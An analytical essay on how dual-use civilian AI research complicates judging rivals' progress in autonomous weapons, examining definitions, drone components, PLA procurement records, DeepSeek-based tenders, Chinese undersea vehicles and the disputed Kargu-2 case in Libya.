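# Dual-Use AI Research and the Difficulty of Judging Rivals' Progress in Autonomous Weapons

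## Autonomous weapons, dual-use research and the argument about fear

An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Some air-defence guns and missiles have worked roughly this way since the 1980s. Newer systems include drones that search an area and attack what they find there. Much of their technology comes from civilian work, including software that recognises objects in video, navigation without a driver or pilot, and small processors for robots. Technology with both civilian and military applications is called dual-use.

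The overlap between civilian and military AI research makes it hard for governments to judge how strong a rival is. American and Chinese analysts can read machine vision papers from the other country without learning much about the weapons it has. China's policy of military-civil fusion adds to the difficulty by drawing civilian firms and universities into military modernisation. Some researchers fear that governments that cannot see what a rival has may assume the worst and buy weapons in response. Whether that fear is justified depends first on how the terms are defined, and then on several claims that can be true or false independently.

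### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The most cited definition of an autonomous weapon comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The 2023 update describes a weapon that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) quotes this phrase in a study of how soldiers work with robots. The Directive's glossary requires the operator to be a person, as the international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) notes, so software that approves its own targets is not an operator.

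A group of government experts has discussed these weapons in Geneva for a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and its latest report contains a second formula. The group adopted the report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as its chair later told a United Nations preparatory meeting. Paragraph 25 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life as the result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Diplomats call this a characterisation and have not yet agreed to call it a definition. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes the draft paragraph as workable and urges states not to narrow it. The paragraph is not yet binding. *Geneva talks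 on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that in November the convention's 128 parties failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

The important word in the Geneva text for judging a rival is "capable". According to an automatic United Nations transcript of the September session, the chair explained that neither the purpose for which engineers designed a system nor its primary function matters. The group had considered proposals based on those criteria and did not adopt them. A weapon can still fall under the characterisation if people chose a category of target beforehand but the system itself determines which objects in that category to attack. This test is hard to apply from outside because the capability is mostly in the software, while contracts and doctrine can offer evidence of purpose. Turkey, which joined the consensus with reservations,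 stated for the record that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data, which are among the first things an inspector would want.

It is not even clear which components count as part of an autonomous weapon. The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), referred to a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and components, but the final version dropped the phrase. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Sari doubts the chair's assurance that the meaning stayed the same. In a network of sensors, analytical software and launchers, the node that spots the target and the node that fires may change from one engagement to the next, so it may be impossible to say in advance which combination is the weapon. Counting airframes may therefore be the wrong way to count autonomous weapons.

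Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both worked on emerging capabilities at the Pentagon, argue that autonomy is a matter of degree and that it is a mistake to treat it as a yes-or-no question, as both formulas do. Their October 2026 piece for the Council on Foreign Relations, *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, defines autonomy by how much discretion a weapon has in selecting and engaging targets, given both its technology and how people choose to use it. The Patriot missile system and the US Navy's close-in guns, which the Pentagon fielded in the 1980s, can detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any human. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that circles until it finds a radar and then dives into it, attacks targets whose precise positions its crew did not know at launch. A bomb that steers itself onto a bridge after a person has picked the bridge has much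 less discretion than any of these weapons.

Horowitz and Kahn also separate weapons from decision-support systems, software that recommends targets or actions to people. Militaries use this software to plan strikes, as US Central Command did with the Maven Smart System during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. People then decide whether to proceed and pass the targets to operators, whose weapons may or may not be autonomous. A military could therefore rely heavily on AI to choose targets and own hardly any autonomous weapons, or the reverse, so evidence about its planning software is poor evidence about its drones.

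In 2026 the Pentagon fell out publicly with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and Horowitz and Kahn attribute this partly to the two sides' different terms. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke of "fully autonomous weapons", while the Pentagon preferred its own term, "autonomous weapon systems". The Harpy plainly fits the Pentagon's term, since it selects and engages targets after activation, but whether it is *fully* autonomous depends on whether the crew's decision to launch it over a particular area counts as human involvement. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, finds the same lack of agreement about terms behind the Pentagon's wider push to put AI into weapons. If the Pentagon and an American company can misunderstand each other about American systems, anyone checking a claim that China "has autonomous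 weapons" first has to establish what the claim means.

### The parts of a drone and their civilian twins

A small drone built to find and hit vehicles can use a detector, a neural network that marks the parts of each camera frame likely to contain a vehicle. A tracker links those marks from frame to frame, so that the drone stays with the same vehicle when it turns or disappears behind a tree. Navigation software estimates the drone's position and plans its path. All of this runs on a processor in the airframe. Control software connects the parts and applies the rules for which objects count as targets, how confident the detector must be, and whether a person has to confirm before the drone attacks.

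Autonomous weapons detect, track and navigate using methods close to those in civilian systems. A driverless car, for example, has to recognise a pedestrian, predict their path and steer accordingly. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) argues that extensions of such methods already allow a robot on tracks to manoeuvre, detect enemy troops and fire on them with a useful success rate. Hepworth and colleagues give the examples of robots that search fields for weeds or disaster sites for survivors. What engineers learn from these robots carries over to military surveillance with little change.

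Other knowledge is hard to transfer from civilian to military use. A surgical robot that works in a civilian hospital faces narrow bandwidth, delays and broken signals in a field hospital, and Hepworth and colleagues conclude that the military version needs new research. A jammed drone has similar problems. Training data are another obstacle. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect the quality and scope of military datasets to limit autonomous weapons more than algorithms will. A large library of labelled images of camouflaged armour has few civilian uses, and the rules for attacking have no civilian equivalent.

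In a comparative study of dual-use technologies, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe define distinguishability as how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use, and integration as how widely a technology is used across a state's armed forces and civilian economy. In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024) applies both terms to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. He rates distinguishability as low for data and very low for algorithms, and considers computing power the most promising place to tell military from civilian use.

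Hickey's ranking does not carry over neatly to drones, because weapons do not need the enormous computing clusters that foundation models do. Horowitz and Kahn point out that software running on board a weapon has to be narrow and well bounded, and that it is not yet clear what a large language model would add. Hickey worries that general models are easy to repurpose, so a narrow vehicle detector should be harder to convert and, to that extent, easier to tell apart from its civilian counterpart. But narrow models run on ordinary chips, so observers lose the clue Hickey weighs most heavily.

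The V-Bat, a drone from the American company Shield AI, can fly in autonomous swarms using ordinary chips. Simmons-Edler and colleagues matched the company's published list of the onboard computing that autonomy requires to a commercial module, Nvidia's Jetson Orin NX. The module came out in 2023, uses a manufacturing process from 2018, and performs 100 trillion operations per second (TOPS). They compared this with 4,800 TOPS, which they took to be the threshold for the 2023 US export controls, and found a 48-fold gap. However, the American rule multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so a module doing 100 trillion 8-bit operations scores about 800, a sixth of the threshold. The smaller gap still supports their conclusion that controls on powerful data-centre chips do not cover the processor such a drone needs. In 2024, they also thought Chinese manufacturers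 would probably soon produce an equivalent. Chips of this class are also used in civilian robots, so purchase records reveal little about who is building weapons.

The airframe is not a much better clue. A remotely piloted drone already has a camera, motors and a flight controller. With a suitable processor and the right software, it can do what the pilot used to do by radio, and changing one rule in that software can make it wait for the pilot's consent again. QinetiQ's MAARS, an armed ground robot, navigates by itself but needs human input before it fires. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that China has made its Wing Loong drones a focus for upgrades that reduce the need for a remote operator. A photograph of one on a runway would probably not show which software it carried. Marketing can also mislead. The US Marine Corps has chosen the Bullfrog, a robotic gun turret, for defence against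 drones, but TechSpot's *The Marines' new AI gun can track and target people* (2026) reports that it can aim at people too.

### From a research result to competent use

Even if an analyst could identify every civilian advance with military uses, most of the work of judging a rival's progress would remain, because a weapon has to pass through several more steps before it can affect a war.

| Step | What exists | Where an outsider might look |
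|---|---|---|
| Research result | A method works in a paper or a laboratory | Publications, patents, open code |
| Prototype | A machine performs the task in a trial | Demonstrations, test ranges, arms fairs |
| Purchase | A military has ordered the machine | Tenders, contracts, budgets |
| Fielded capability | Units hold it in numbers, have trained on it and can use it in combat | Deliveries, exercises |
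| Competent use | Commanders get reliable results against an enemy who adapts | Combat |

Civilian research bears directly on the first row only. By 2021, about 48 universities and 45 enterprises in China were working on uncrewed undersea vehicles, according to figures that Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite. These figures don't show how many armed vehicles the Chinese navy has, whether they work, or whether any crew has practised with them.

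The gaps between the steps can be wide even for a rich state that announces its intentions, as the American record shows. In 2001 Congress ordered the Pentagon to make a third of its deep-strike aircraft unmanned by 2010 and a third of its ground combat vehicles by 2015, a timetable that Simmons-Edler and colleagues call overly aggressive. A foreign analyst who treated the law as a forecast would have overrated American forces for over a decade. In 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a programme to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years, and Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, reported immense technological and personnel challenges in procurement and development. Organisation is slower still, and Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, described a headquarters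 for this kind of fighting that was still taking shape at the start of December 2026, two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed it.

Civilian research is some evidence of a state's military potential. Hickey uses the term "convertibility costs" for the effort of turning a civilian capability into a military one, which includes further research, fitting the software to military hardware, and testing it in military conditions. The time this takes also matters, since a slow conversion gives observers longer to notice. A state with many good robotics engineers can presumably convert faster once it decides to. But this only indicates what the state could build, and it would still have to develop a prototype and buy the weapons before it had any.

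A short list of publications does not prove that a state is weak, either. Much of the software that autonomous weapons need is open source, as Simmons-Edler and colleagues stress, and the chips are on general sale, so a state with a mediocre research record can assemble a serviceable weapon from other people's work.

### The argument, premise by premise

A threat assessment is an estimate of what a rival can do and intends to do. A security dilemma arises when one state's defensive steps make others less secure and lead them to arm. An arms race is a competitive build-up in which each side arms substantially in response to the other. By this definition, two states that both buy drones because drones did well in Ukraine are not in an arms race.

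With those in hand, the argument about fear runs as follows.

1. Civilian and military autonomy share most of their algorithms, chips and engineering skills.
2. A government watching from outside therefore cannot tell how far a rival's weapons have come.
3. Its analysts, short of evidence, misjudge the rival, and they tend to overrate it.
4. The government arms more than it would have done with an accurate picture.
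5. The rival sees this build-up just as dimly, and responds in kind.

The first two premises together make up the claim that civilian research hides military autonomy. The third is that hiding it distorts threat assessments, and the last two are that this distortion drives states to arm.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues make much of this argument, though not in this form. They call many AI algorithms inherently dual-use. They say civilian and military models of Chinese undersea vehicles are increasingly hard to tell apart, and Tianjin's city government promotes dozens of these vehicles as fit for both purposes. They complain that governments and manufacturers are vague about how autonomous their weapons are. They warn that poor transparency could leave humanity "sleepwalking into an AWS arms race", and believe that clear, agreed levels of autonomy would ease tensions between competitors.

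The third premise is a reconstruction, because the paper's discussion of overestimation is about leaders who overrate their *own* new systems when too few outsiders have assessed them. The paper also describes other causes of the arms race, mainly the weapons' military value and the fact that a war is politically easier to wage when it kills fewer of one's own soldiers. Neither cause depends on states misjudging their rivals. Hickey comes closer to the premise, arguing that low distinguishability can lead to misunderstanding and unintended escalation between states. However, he writes about foundation models and offers a framework for thinking about the risk, without measuring it.

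That third premise also looks like the weakest. Poor evidence makes an estimate less certain but does not by itself raise it. Analysts with little evidence may just as easily miss a real programme, leading their government to arm too little. The argument needs an extra assumption to link uncertainty to fear, for instance that officials face worse consequences for underrating an enemy than for overrating one, or that they plan for the worst case whatever the central estimate is. Both assumptions are plausible and can be tested.

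The claim about concealment would be stronger if competent observers with access to the same open material could not agree whether a weapon was autonomous, or learned that it was only after its use. It would be weaker if other sources, such as Chinese procurement records, revealed what the research literature does not. Ordinary secrecy could also explain the difficulty. Armies keep targeting software secret whether or not similar software has civilian uses, and a manufacturer may be vague about a loitering munition (a drone like the Harpy, which waits over an area for a target) for commercial or military reasons. To attribute the difficulty to dual-use research in particular, one would want evidence that states judge dual-use weapons less accurately than equally secret weapons with no civilian counterpart.

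Testing for distortion means comparing estimates of a rival's progress with what later turned out to be true. The comparison has to show that the estimates tended to exaggerate, and give some sign that civilian ambiguity was the cause, rather than domestic politics or a rival's bluff. The true figures for autonomous weapons are mostly still secret, so much of the evidence has to come from older weapons whose archives have opened. If past errors ran in both directions, the argument would be weaker.

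The claim that governments arm out of fear is the hardest of the claims to establish, because it concerns what a government would have done with more accurate information about its rival. The best evidence would be spending that rose after an alarming estimate and fell after a correction. Experiments can isolate the mechanism by varying what people know about a rival and then asking what they would buy, but the participants are not running a ministry. Budgets that climb regardless of the estimates would count against the claim, as would programmes that officials began for other reasons and only later justified by citing a rival. Official statements about the threat are weak evidence either way, because a defence ministry that merely wants a larger budget has good reason to say the same things as one that is afraid.

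## Procurement records, publications and supplier lists

The Chinese military buys more openly than its reputation for secrecy would suggest. A People's Liberation Army (PLA) procurement platform posts about 25,000 notices a day, according to Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*. These include requests for proposals, in which a unit describes what it wants and invites bids, and award notices, which name the winner and often the price. American analysts search both for AI-related notices, then look up the suppliers in company websites, business registers, patents and research papers. Kirchberger (2023), in *China's Submarine Industrial Base*, points out that job advertisements on Chinese university websites can also hold valuable detail about a company's work.

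If an outsider could follow China's autonomous weapons through these papers, the claim that civilian research hides military autonomy would be in trouble.

### One contract, from keyword to conclusion

East China Normal University is a civilian institution. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which rates Chinese universities by their defence ties, put it in the low-risk group. In 2023 or 2024 the university won a military contract for "Semantic Modeling Software for Navigation Environment of Unmanned Platforms and Platform Modification Materials". *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists the contract.

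The researchers first searched notices for a long list of Chinese terms, including the word for "unmanned", which appears in this notice's title. They then searched the titles alone for a second list of keywords. That list is broad and includes "data", "server", "analysis" and "experiment", though a further list of words counted against a notice. Separately, they gave each notice to GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, with a definition of "AI-related". If the keywords and the model agreed, they accepted the answer, and if not, a person decided. The model also extracted the price, the winner and the other bidders, and the researchers checked a subset by hand.

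CSET counts any non-medical purchase as "AI-related" if it *may* involve AI software, hardware that may carry such software, or the collection, processing or labelling of data. Navigation software for unmanned platforms easily meets this definition, but many databases would too, so the term is best read loosely in all of CSET's totals.

McFaul and colleagues suggest that the software may do semantic mapping, in which a robot's map records what things are (a road, a wall, a doorway) as well as where they are. They cite the contract as one piece of evidence that civilian universities supply the PLA with technology with clear military applications.

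This is persuasive evidence that a military buyer paid the university for work on unmanned platforms, which a reader of its journal articles might never have known. But it is weak evidence about weapons, because the platform could be a supply truck or an armed robot, and a delivery robot needs much the same map. An award notice also does not record whether the software worked or whether anyone ordered more of it.

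### Military-civil fusion in the award notices

Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it central to his defence policy. One of its aims is to bring civilian firms and universities into a defence market that a few state-owned conglomerates have long dominated. The CSET study provides rare evidence of how far they have entered that market.

McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 award notices from January 2023 to December 2024. They found that 3,789 organisations bid and 1,560 won at least one contract, and they researched the 338 that won two or more. Nearly three-quarters of these 338 (243) are companies that report no state ownership, and two-thirds of those companies were founded after 2010.

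| Repeat winners | Number | Contracts | Total of known values | Average known value | Contracts with no value given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 | 21% |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 | 36% |
| Firms reporting no state ownership | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 | 22% |

(The first two figures for state-owned enterprises follow by arithmetic from the others.)

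The private firms are numerous and mostly small. Eleven of the fifteen most successful suppliers were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with defence ties. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates won 92 contracts. China Electronics Technology Group, which makes military radars and software for drone swarms, won 90, the most of any state-owned enterprise. iFlytek Digital, a speech-recognition company that also won a contract for a decision-support system, was the only firm outside the state sector to win at least 20. This evidence suggests that military-civil fusion has added many small suppliers to an established group of large state-linked ones. McFaul and colleagues are not sure that the policy caused even that change, since China's civilian technology sector grew enormously over the same years.

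Sichuan Tengden, founded in 2016, has gone much further than the other companies. It sold the PLA Rocket Force a medium-sized combat drone, the TB-001, which the force has flown on surveillance missions around Japan and Taiwan. McFaul and colleagues describe this as one of the first known cases of a firm outside the state sector supplying a complete military system. But the company is civilian only in a loose sense, because its founder was previously a deputy director at a state aircraft design institute and two provincial-level governments invested heavily in it.

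Hidden ownership is a problem throughout the data because the researchers relied on what companies disclose about themselves. They accept that many seemingly private companies almost certainly have informal or concealed ties to the state. Crediting subsidiaries' contracts to their declared parents cut the list of repeat winners from 439 to 338. Identifying undeclared parents would presumably shorten it further.

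The published contracts are also small compared with China's military spending of several hundred billion dollars a year. The 2,090 notices that give a value total $535.5 million over two years, or about $256,000 each. This excludes classified contracts, so the true total is higher, but nobody outside China can say by how much.

Because notices from January to April 2023 are missing, McFaul and colleagues compared May to December of each year (eight months, though they say seven). They counted 1,039 notices in 2023 and 1,249 in 2024, which is a rise of 20 percent, not the 16 percent they report. They may have divided the increase by the later figure, which gives just under 17 percent. Their figure for value, a rise of 12.5 percent from $162.8 million to $183.2 million, is correct. This growth is moderate, and some of it could come from a change in what the PLA chose to publish.

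An earlier CSET study, from 2021, found 343 contracts for AI equipment in more than 66,000 procurement records from 2020, and estimated that the PLA probably spends over $1.6 billion a year on AI, roughly as much as the US military. The published awards for 2023 and 2024 total less than $270 million a year. The two figures are compatible because the first is an estimate of all spending and the second includes only published prices. Still, an official could cite CSET selectively to make Chinese military AI look six times bigger or smaller.

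### What a request can show

In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) looked at an earlier stage of the buying process, examining more than 9,000 requests for proposals from the same two years. They concentrated on command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting. They left most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles for later studies, so the collection has yielded less about autonomous weapons than its size suggests.

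The researchers kept requests for unmanned systems that had a part in command or reconnaissance. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for data links within mixed swarms of unmanned vehicles, or for robotic dogs to be used in observation. Many were for software that finds, identifies and tracks targets, in every domain from the seabed to orbit. The researchers found no request for a major weapons system.

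A request is good evidence that somebody in the PLA wanted something, thought it worth paying for, and believed a Chinese supplier might be able to make it. Often it is also evidence of a gap, since a unit that already had a working system for controlling 80 aircraft would have less reason to ask for one. But the unit might want a replacement, or another unit might have had such a system for years. A request is not evidence that the system exists, and Probasco and colleagues say the requests do not show whether any proposal led to a workable product that the PLA adopted. Budgets were mostly small and deadlines often only three to six months, which suggests to them that the PLA was trying things out and expected many to fail.

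The PLA wants software to help commanders decide, and Probasco and colleagues trace part of this interest to the PLA's distrust of its own officers' judgement. A hasty analyst could therefore read a request for such software either as alarming evidence that China is automating command or as comforting evidence that its officers are weak.

The gap between the 9,000 requests and the 2,857 awards does not show that two-thirds of the PLA's ideas came to nothing. The requests include early declarations of intent as well as formal tenders, so one project may appear more than once, and the PLA need not publish every award.

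Outsiders also cannot verify the work. The requests have since gone offline, and Probasco and colleagues left out references to individual documents because the material is sensitive. They invite questions about sources, but a sceptical reader can't simply look up the request for 80 aircraft to check the translation.

The same three researchers wrote about unmanned systems in *Foreign Affairs* in March 2026. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* summarises them as finding that the PLA "is testing" AI for unmanned combat vehicles. A procurement request alone would not establish that testing had begun, because testing comes after the request.

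### Tenders that name DeepSeek

DeepSeek is a Chinese company whose language models anyone can download, and its name is easy to search for. In October 2025, Cheung and Lau reported for the Jamestown Foundation that they had found dozens of PLA procurement documents from the previous six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Private companies had won most of the contracts. Reuters saw a dozen such tenders from that year and only one that named Qwen, Alibaba's rival model (Taipei Times, 2025). The platform would have posted over four million notices in six months at a rate of 25,000 a day, so the DeepSeek tenders are a tiny part of what the PLA buys.

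The PLA has since looked at a wider range of models. A report by two US House committees cites procurement records in which the PLA sought servers that could run AI models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, for a command system, according to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026). The PLA had also explored using models from Moonshot AI and MiniMax on isolated networks to write software and run AI agents.

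Much of this procurement is for office work. McFaul and Bresnick reported in April 2026, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, that a unit had asked the previous August for a DeepSeek system to translate, extract information, draft documents and analyse flight paths. The tender closest to autonomous weapons in their account is for a DeepSeek-based system to command a "cluster" of unmanned vehicles. Their description leaves open the key question of whether that system would choose targets or only pass on people's orders.

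McFaul and Bresnick write that the PLA "is deploying those models for military use cases", but they also concede that public procurement documents do not support comprehensive claims about what the PLA has adopted. The concession is sounder, and readers who remember only the first statement will believe more about Chinese forces than the tenders justify.

Chinese research papers show disagreement about whether the technology works, and the PLA's own researchers are more doubtful than its tenders suggest. According to Cheung and Lau, experts at the Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy judged DeepSeek's R1 model too large for small autonomous platforms. They thought another model, V3, was better suited, but found that it reasoned less deeply and sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. Defence institutes reported fluctuating delays, results that were hard to reproduce on a strained network,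 and tests too small to support firm conclusions. Other Chinese researchers claim that DeepSeek is compact enough to run on a drone.

Company announcements are the least reliable of these sources. In February 2025 the state arms maker Norinco unveiled the P60, a DeepSeek-powered vehicle that can carry out combat-support operations by itself at 50 kilometres an hour. TechCentral's *How Beijing's army of robot dogs and AI drones could redefine warfare* (2025) reports that Communist Party officials promoted it as an early showcase of how AI would help China catch up with the United States. The unveiling was meant to impress and does not show how many vehicles the army ordered.

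### Undersea vehicles for fish and submarines

Civilian and military uses overlap most closely under water. A count from 2021 lists at least 48 universities and 45 enterprises working on Chinese undersea vehicles. Horowitz (2026) still used that count in testimony to a congressional commission on China in March 2026, which suggests that little has replaced it. Because it counts organisations, a small laboratory adds as much to the total as a shipyard.

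CSET's *Leviathan Wakes*, an article on the same fleet, drew on defence companies' advertisements, military writings, research papers and material from state institutes. These sources were enough to describe vehicles and projects, but not to establish which craft the defence industry was developing or how the PLA might use them in a war. Indonesian fishermen had been hauling up Chinese gliders since 2018, three years before China first declassified the research programme behind them.

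Probasco and colleagues found it difficult, if not impossible, to tell whether a maritime request was for research, routine safety or military operations. Software that tracks migrating fish can also help detect an undersea vehicle, and a seabed map is as useful for finding cables as for mining or environmental research. The researchers assumed a military or security purpose because the PLA was the buyer and has a strong interest in monitoring the sea.

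This is reasonable, but it is also the clearest case in the procurement studies of an observer being unable to tell military from civilian use. The documents didn't settle the question, so the analysts assumed the more worrying answer. That assumption is probably right most of the time when the buyer is military. If analysts also applied it to the 48 universities, they would mistake a good deal of oceanography for naval work.

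China may have little wish to clear up this uncertainty. Horowitz argues that ambiguity about the location, payload and mission of undersea systems is a strategic asset because it makes competitors cautious. Some of the ambiguity may therefore be deliberate, whatever the technology's civilian uses.

### What China can learn from American openness

Chinese analysts can use the same method on the United States, and they have better material to work with. The PLA has tried to automate this work. Some of the requests that Probasco and colleagues read were for AI that would collect and digest foreign laboratory research, think-tank reports and news of technological trends.

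OODA Loop's *Robotics*, a public web page updated nightly, lists 568 active US procurements for unmanned and robotic systems, including a Navy request for an autonomous swarming force. Robotics Press' *Weekly Intelligence Roundup* (2026) put the Pentagon's budget for autonomous warfare in fiscal year 2027 at $54 billion, an increase of 24,000 percent. The same week, it also reported a $392 million contract for the boat maker Saronic and $986 million for the Air Force's drone wingmen.

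An analyst in Beijing who took the 24,000 percent increase at face value would be badly misled. The figure implies a starting point of about $225 million, but the United States was already spending far more than that on drones. Robotics Press calls the change a "budget consolidation", so at least part of it may be existing money under a new heading. A budget is also only a plan. The plans for Replicator, the Pentagon's 2023 drone programme, and the difficulties it ran into were both public.

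American civilian AI is easier still to study, because Chinese researchers can use it. Baptista (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, that some of them have used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI for defence purposes. This gives them first-hand knowledge of the models but little insight into the targeting software in an American drone, which is as secret as its Chinese equivalent.

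The 2021 CSET study found that the PLA regarded the United States as a "strong enemy" and a role model in AI. McFaul and Bresnick write that Chinese leaders hope AI will let the PLA narrow the gap with American forces or overtake them, which implies that these leaders think the PLA is behind. Many of the requests are for ways to find American submarines or counter American satellites, which fits this view.

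Chinese writers are also candid about problems at home. Contributors to the *PLA Daily*, the military's newspaper, have complained that drone warfare moves too fast for China's chain of command, citing Ukraine's battle-management system, Delta, for comparison, according to DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026). The newspaper has long maintained that AI will not replace commanders, but Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, thinks it may no longer be able to keep that promise. For hard evidence about drones, Chinese analysts look to Ukraine at least as much as to America. Lee and Bondar (2026), in *Learning Without Bleeding*, trace how the PLA adopts battlefield innovations from Ukraine in its training, procurement and hardware.

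*Lessons Learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), from the Institute for the Study of War in Washington, reviews Chinese publications on unmanned warfare and concludes that the PLA may be preparing for a technologically advanced drone war unlike the attrition of current battlefields. It allows that the Chinese approach may turn out to be the better one.

Nobody appears to have tested whether America's greater openness gives China better estimates of America than America has of China, and the Chinese government's assessments are secret. Openness should help most with estimating budgets and schedules, and least with estimating how well the software performs. Its greatest value to China may be that American failures become public too. Chinese readers could follow Replicator's troubles in the American press while the programme was still running, whereas American readers have few comparable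 accounts of failed PLA projects.

### Hidden by civilian industry, or exposed by it?

Civilian suppliers may well make Chinese weapons easier to follow. Seth Hosford, in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026), calls data from China's civilian drone companies and research institutes a "treasure trove" for anyone assessing its future military technology. A firm that wants customers and investors has to advertise. JOUAV, a drone maker that won 12 of the contracts in the CSET data, is listed on the Shanghai stock exchange and says it has more than 400 patents. Some research institutes that belong to state arms conglomerates have much lower public profiles.

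The PLA also has to be specific about what it needs if it wants unfamiliar companies to bid. Probasco and colleagues found the requests strikingly explicit, even on space and cyber operations, and attributed this largely to the PLA's wish to reach commercial vendors outside the traditional defence industry. Orders placed privately with a state arsenal do not leave a similar public record.

Procurement records can reveal a military use that the hardware does not, because they name the buyer. A DJI quadcopter or a Unitree robotic dog is the same machine whoever buys it, so a photograph would not reveal its purpose. McFaul and Bresnick have seen procurement documents in which the PLA requested both.

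Outsiders can learn who works for the PLA and what they are working on, so the simple claim that dual-use research leaves them in the dark is wrong on those points. The claim holds up better for the later stages of a project. McFaul and colleagues note that a company which does well on a public contract may later win invitation-only or sole-source work that the PLA does not publish. Public evidence is therefore clearest when a project is small and experimental, and it tends to become scarcer as the project approaches units in the field. Ordinary military secrecy explains this, and it would hide a missile built by a state arsenal just as well.

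Hosford's claim is about technology that *may* contribute to Chinese military capabilities in the future, and the civilian record is strongest on that subject. The record gives a fair idea of what China could build in a few years but a poor idea of what its units have now. Readers can easily confuse the two, particularly when they have thousands of documents and no deliveries to compare them with.

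The PLA publishes procurement requests because it needs bidders, but it can restrict access whenever it decides that foreign readers are learning too much. The requests used in the 2026 study have already disappeared from the web.

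## Weapons seen in combat, in wreckage and on display

The public record of a Chinese weapon tends to end as the weapon approaches the units that will use it. By then it may appear in a parade or on a battlefield, and if it crashes, somebody can take it apart. A wreck is much better evidence that a machine exists than a tender is, but it may not show how far the machine acted by itself. In the best-known case, analysts have been unable to settle that question since 2021.

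### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a loitering munition from the Turkish company STM. In March 2020, forces loyal to Libya's Government of National Accord, which Turkey supported, went on the offensive against those of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. The drone became famous because of a passage in the UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021). According to the Panel, unmanned combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down Haftar's convoys and retreating troops. The autonomous systems could attack without a data link to their operators, which the Panel called "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

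The Panel had claimed less than press reports such as The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time*. The word "or" leaves open whether a Kargu-2 or a remotely piloted aircraft attacked any particular convoy, and the sentence about data links describes how the weapons worked without giving a date, a place or a victim. The "significant casualties" in the report's next paragraph were Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), a legal analysis from West Point, notes that the Panel did not say for certain that such weapons had killed anyone.

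The evidence behind the passage is also thin. A footnote to this part of the report lists confidential military sources, reporting by the UN mission, two published analyses of the war, social media commentary and the Panel's own analysis. It does not list a flight log or any recovered software. The Panel dated its identification of the Kargu-2 transfer to 27 May 2020, two months after the offensive began and only days before Haftar's forces had to leave the outskirts of Tripoli. The drones may have arrived earlier, but the Panel could place them in Libya for only a short period during the retreat from Tripoli.

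According to The Independent, STM said that its Kargu drone used machine learning to classify objects and to "select and engage targets", and that 20 of the drones could work together. After the UN report came out, STM denied that the Kargu could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. Neither statement is strong evidence by itself, because the first helped to sell drones and the second came after UN experts had linked the product to a Turkish breach of an arms embargo.

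KPBS (2021), an American public broadcaster, reported that people can operate the Kargu-2 either autonomously or manually. If so, even an intact Kargu-2 recovered in Libya would not show which mode its crew had chosen, unless it had kept a record of the flight. No flight record or crew testimony has become public, so public evidence shows only that a drone with an advertised autonomous mode was in Libya during the offensive.

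STM is not unusual. Simmons-Edler and colleagues count at least 24 models of loitering munition from 16 countries, drawing on a 2023 survey by Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts. Until about 2015 the main one in service was the Israeli Harpy, which attacks radars. Makers have since added models that target armoured vehicles and people. Besides the Kargu-2 and two Israeli models for fighting in cities, at least 14 others have specifications that suggest they can pick out an individual and follow or kill them without an operator.

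Specifications give little more than hints of what a weapon can do autonomously. Bode and Watts found that makers and governments were often vague about what the targeting software could do, and about whether anyone had used it in combat without human oversight. This vagueness presumably helps manufacturers sell the same drone to buyers who want autonomy and to buyers whose lawyers don't want it. It also means that a count of models with autonomous features partly reflects what manufacturers advertise.

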